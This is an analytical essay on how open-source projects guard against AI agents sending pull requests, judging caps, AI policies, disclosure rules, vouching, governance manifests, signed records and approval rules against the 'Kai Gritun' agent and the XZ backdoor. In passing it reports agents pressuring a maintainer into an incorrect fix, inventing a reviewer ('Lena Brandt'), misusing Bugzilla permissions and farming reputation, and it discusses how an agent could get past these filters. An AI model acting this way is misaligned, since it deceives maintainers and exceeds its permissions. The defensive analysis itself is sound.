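Kai Gritun would rarely have reached the cap, so it didn't need an exemption. It would have struggled to get one, because its account was too new for any sensible age limit and it had rarely contributed to the same project more than once. A more patient operator could get the age exemption by leaving an account alone until it was old enough. The exemption for merges is harder to get because merges only count in the repository that accepted them, so a contributor can't collect them in quiet projects and use them in a famous one. That rule is sensible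 if, as Gomez Tejeiro and colleagues found, experience in many other communities does little to predict whether a project will accept someone's code.

Pipeline Mag's main complaint is that such rules screen requests by sender and penalize newcomers for other people's bad requests. A month-old account might belong to a student with a good fix. But a new account can still send a request under the cap, so the exemption hinders newcomers much less than closing a project does.

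Choinière left GRASS's list of exceptions empty, at least until somebody complained. This small precaution doesn't depend on recognising an attacker, so the project would still have some protection if one took over a close collaborator's account.

### Written rules about AI

Many projects have also written down what contributors may do with AI. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) covers the rules of 209 projects. Of these, 118 came from an earlier search of the 1,000 most-starred repositories that met certain conditions, and 106 came from a volunteer-run list, with 15 appearing in both. Claude drafted the classifications of the policies, and the researchers then checked every project by hand.

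They found that 42 projects prohibit AI-generated contributions and another 34 allow them under conditions, chiefly that the contributor understands the code. Most of the rest permit AI, often with procedural requirements. These proportions are a poor guide to open source in general because they vary with how the projects were selected. On the volunteers' list, 36% of projects ban AI, while 69% of the popular repositories with a policy allow it. Most popular repositories had no policy.

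The 42 projects gave these reasons for their bans, and many gave several:

| Reason | Projects |
|---|---|
| Reviewing AI-generated work takes too much of maintainers' time | 34 |
| The code is often wrong in ways that are hard to see | 33 |
| It may contain copyrighted material or break a licence | 24 |
| Contributors cannot certify that they have the right to submit it | 15 |
| It damages trust and conversation between people | 15 |
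| Contributors do not learn from it | 14 |
| AI companies exploit workers, use others' work without consent or harm the environment | 8 |
| It may introduce security flaws | 3 |

Only three projects mentioned security, and they were worried about accidental flaws in AI-written code. The common reasons the study lists don't include fear of an agent that earns trust in order to abuse it. Projects mostly wrote these rules to save reviewers' time and keep out poor code, so any success at stopping a patient attacker would be a coincidence.

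Some of the reasons do fit Kai Gritun. The team behind the programming language Zig treats reviewing a first pull request as an investment in someone who may become a regular contributor. According to its policy, time spent on AI-assisted work "does nothing to help them add new, confident, trustworthy contributors." Kai Gritun rarely came back to a project, so nearly all the investment reviewers made in it was probably wasted.

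The ban would have worked only if Kai Gritun had obeyed it or a maintainer had recognised the account as an AI. The same is true of narrower rules for newcomers or agents. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* mentions that Transformers refuses AI-generated code from first-time contributors and that pip-tools, a program for managing Python packages, refuses automatically submitted pull requests. Both rules would have covered Kai Gritun's typical pull request, but the one it sent to ESLint Plugin Unicorn looked like an ordinary person's.

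Six projects in Robles and German's collection limit outsiders to work that maintainers have already discussed or accepted. One of them is ESLint, the program that ESLint Plugin Unicorn extends. This rule keeps out unwanted features and unnecessary rewrites, but it would have done less against Kai Gritun because the account looked for bugs that users had already reported.

### Would a disclosure rule have helped?

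Matplotlib allows AI-generated code if the contributor discloses it, but not AI-written bug descriptions. Six other projects in the study make the same distinction. Tests can catch some faults in code, but a maintainer who receives a convincing report of a bug that doesn't exist may spend hours trying to reproduce it. Fedora's council decided in October 2025 to allow AI-assisted contributions, but contributors remain responsible for what they submit and must disclose substantial use of AI.

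Matplotlib has since been able to enforce its rules against MJ Rathbun because the account identified itself as an agent. Fedora's policy gave Adam Williamson firm grounds to object to the agent in Bugzilla, but it didn't help him detect that an AI was doing the work.

Kai Gritun's case might have been more like the Matplotlib one if projects had asked whether it was an AI. The account had told Lawson that it was, so it was not trying to hide this from everybody. A language model also tends to follow instructions it finds in a project's files, unless its operator has told it otherwise. If every contributor had been required to fill in a form with a question about AI, Kai Gritun might well have answered honestly.

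If the account had lied, the rule would still have had some use, since a false answer would have given maintainers a clear reason to undo the merge or block the account later. In the slop study, maintainers cited a breach of their AI policy in 141 cases, more often than any other stated reason. But an honest answer can get a contribution rejected, as Miguel de Icaza found when Godot turned down his fix. That gives people who need AI's help with English or an unfamiliar language a reason to keep quiet about using it. Robles and German want policies to leave room for such contributors.

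The researchers treat autonomous agents as a separate problem. A person who uses an AI tool to write a fix decides to send it and can answer for it, but an autonomous agent may send one that no human chose or even saw. They recommend that every project say whether it accepts such submissions. If it does, a human operator should take responsibility for them. Otherwise, the project should refuse them. This advice is based partly on the researchers' own reasoning about how open source works, and it doesn't describe what most of the 209 projects do.

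Requiring a named operator would have answered one of the main questions about Kai Gritun, which was who would repair the code if something went wrong. An honest operator could comply very easily, but a dishonest one could easily give a false name, because GitHub's free accounts don't require a real one. Nobody has found the person behind the name "Jia Tan", for example.

### Vouching for strangers

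Ghostty, a terminal program, limits AI use by outsiders but lets its maintainers use their own judgement. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, went further in February 2026 by releasing Vouch, a tool that projects use to keep a list of people vouched for by someone they trust. A project can automatically close requests from anyone not on its list. It can also denounce people to keep them out, and accept other projects' lists. Vouch resembles the web of trust that johnfrombluff suggested on LWN five months before Kai Gritun appeared.

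Vouching would have interfered with Kai Gritun's method more than a cap would. The account would have had to persuade somebody in each project before sending its one fix, and a profile less than two weeks old had no obvious person to vouch for it. Even if it had succeeded, the extra conversation would have slowed its work on 95 projects and given more maintainers a chance to ask questions.

But an agent can hold such a conversation. Kai Gritun's replies to Sorhus were polite and relevant, and would probably have been enough for many maintainers to vouch for it. Shared lists also create a new risk, because if one careless project accepts an account and twenty others rely on its list, the account gains entry to all of them. A farmed reputation would then be worth more.

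The tool also wouldn't have stopped Jia Tan once Lasse Collin trusted them, because Collin would have had no reason to refuse to vouch for them. He knew Jia Tan better than most maintainers know the strangers they vouch for.

The main burden falls on people with no one to vouch for them. A student at a well-connected university can ask a teacher or a friend, while someone equally capable who works alone has to approach a busy maintainer. Maintainers also have to spend time on these introductions, though perhaps less than they would spend on unwanted code.

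### A file of rules that agents can read

In *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a more detailed set of rules that both people and software can read. They examined 50 GitHub repositories. Many had files to help agents build and test the code, and some also had scattered rules about AI. None had a single project-wide set of rules linking the risk of a change to the evidence a contributor must supply and the checks a maintainer must make.

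The proposed solution, called an Agent Governance Manifest, is a file in the repository where the project sorts changes by risk, lists the evidence it expects, and specifies who is responsible and what should hold up a review. A project might require little for a documentation fix but much more for a change to how users log in. A contributor's agent reads the file and prepares a package with the risk level, the evidence and a note of anything missing. A human contributor confirms the package. The maintainer then sees whether the request is ready for review and decides whether to accept it.

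To test this on reviewers, the researchers gave 15 participants several tasks each, some with material based on the manifest and some without. Participants gave exactly the right risk label in 37 of 38 cases with the material and in 15 of 37 without it. They rated the help they got at 6.14 out of 7 with the material and 3.27 without it. In a separate test, 15 other people used agents to prepare packages for 45 tasks. Every package had the main facts right, and 41 also met all the formal requirements.

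This result is encouraging, but it mainly shows that reviewers find information more easily when someone has set it out for them. The test did not establish whether they would accept fewer harmful changes from someone trying to fool them.

Kai Gritun could probably have satisfied a manifest easily. Its known fixes were small, and its change to ESLint Plugin Unicorn came with tests and a clear account of the change's limits. An agent could prepare the rest of the package in seconds. Only the human's confirmation might have caused trouble, but an agent that controls the account can tick that box too. The manifest therefore suits honest contributors who want to know what a project expects. Each project would have to write and maintain its own, which adds work for maintainers who may not have written an AI policy yet.

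It might have helped more at Anaconda. If the project had required a test showing that installation failed before the agent's change and worked after it, the maintainer would have had firmer evidence than the agent's long explanations. A maintainer can ask for such a test without a manifest, but with a rule they don't have to argue about it.

### What records can and cannot prove

Eugene Neelou recommended a machine-checkable record for each change, and parts of it already exist. A contributor can sign a commit with a cryptographic key, which shows that someone with the key made the commit. A project can also publish a signed record of which version of its code a package was built from and which system built it.

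Such records could have exposed the part of the XZ backdoor that was only in the release files, and perhaps the malicious versions of Axios, which the attackers published with a stolen login.

But Sorhus would have learned nothing new about Kai Gritun from records of this kind. A perfect record would have shown that the kaigritun account wrote the change, that 18 checks passed and that Sorhus merged it, all of which was already public. Even a trustworthy statement that a particular language model wrote the code would not have explained why the model's operator wanted the code merged. Jia Tan's early commits could also have passed every such test, since they did come from Jia Tan and most were harmless.

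The main drawback of these records is the work of setting them up, and newcomers have one more thing to learn. People can also become too confident if they take a green mark for a package's origin as a promise that its contents are safe.

### Limiting what a reputation can buy

Any measure that could have kept Kai Gritun out requires a project either to identify unwanted contributors or to turn away many other people too. A project can instead assume that it will sometimes trust the wrong person, and limit what that person can do alone. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) argues that this year's limits address the number of requests but not the problem of trust. In both the XZ and Shai-Hulud attacks, the malicious releases came from accounts that people already trusted. Chiang thinks open source needs more capacity for review and better management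 of permissions.

GitHub announced in *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) that public repositories would block the `pull_request_target` workflow trigger unless they explicitly allowed it. The trigger can expose a project's stored passwords and keys to code in a stranger's pull request, the kind of weakness that hackerbot-claw looked for. Projects that rely on the trigger have to check their workflows and opt in. The block works equally well against people, scripts and agents. It would have made no difference to Kai Gritun, which is not known to have attacked any workflow.

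Projects can also require a second person to approve each change. On GitHub, they can require that person to have write access, so an invented user like the AISI agent's "Lena Brandt" could not give the approval. The rule would have given the Anaconda team another chance to stop the incorrect fix, because the agent would have had to wear down two people. It probably would not have stopped Kai Gritun's change to ESLint Plugin Unicorn, and it should not have, because the code was correct.

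A second reviewer may not be very independent, though. Jia Tan talked Collin into additions he disliked. The rule also takes time, which is what projects lack most. A project with one maintainer can't follow it at all, and many widely used libraries have only one. It would make more sense to require two approvals only for sensitive parts, such as login code, automated workflows and the files that build a release.

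Release rights matter even more. If Collin had kept the sole right to publish releases, Jia Tan could not have added the extra malicious files without his help. Requiring two people to approve every release would also have protected Axios, where the attackers needed to trick only one maintainer.

But Collin shared the work because he was ill, unpaid and behind. Restricting release rights would have given some of that work back to him. It can also delay an urgent security fix if the only person who can publish is asleep or on holiday. Giving a second person release rights gives attackers another account to steal, unless both people must approve each release.

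Projects could also revoke old permissions. If the Fedora account's Bugzilla permissions had covered only its owner's packages, the agent would have done less damage, whoever was running it. Revoking permissions takes a little more administration and might annoy longtime volunteers who have to ask for access they once had.

None of these precautions would have changed what Kai Gritun did in its two weeks, because it had not asked for any power. They would have mattered if the account had come back to Nx or ESLint Plugin Unicorn, sent good fixes for a year and then offered to help with releases. By then the account would have been old enough to pass many of the filters that projects adopted in 2026, and its merged fixes in the project would have exempted it from the cap. The maintainers could still have accepted its fixes without giving it the right to publish them alone.
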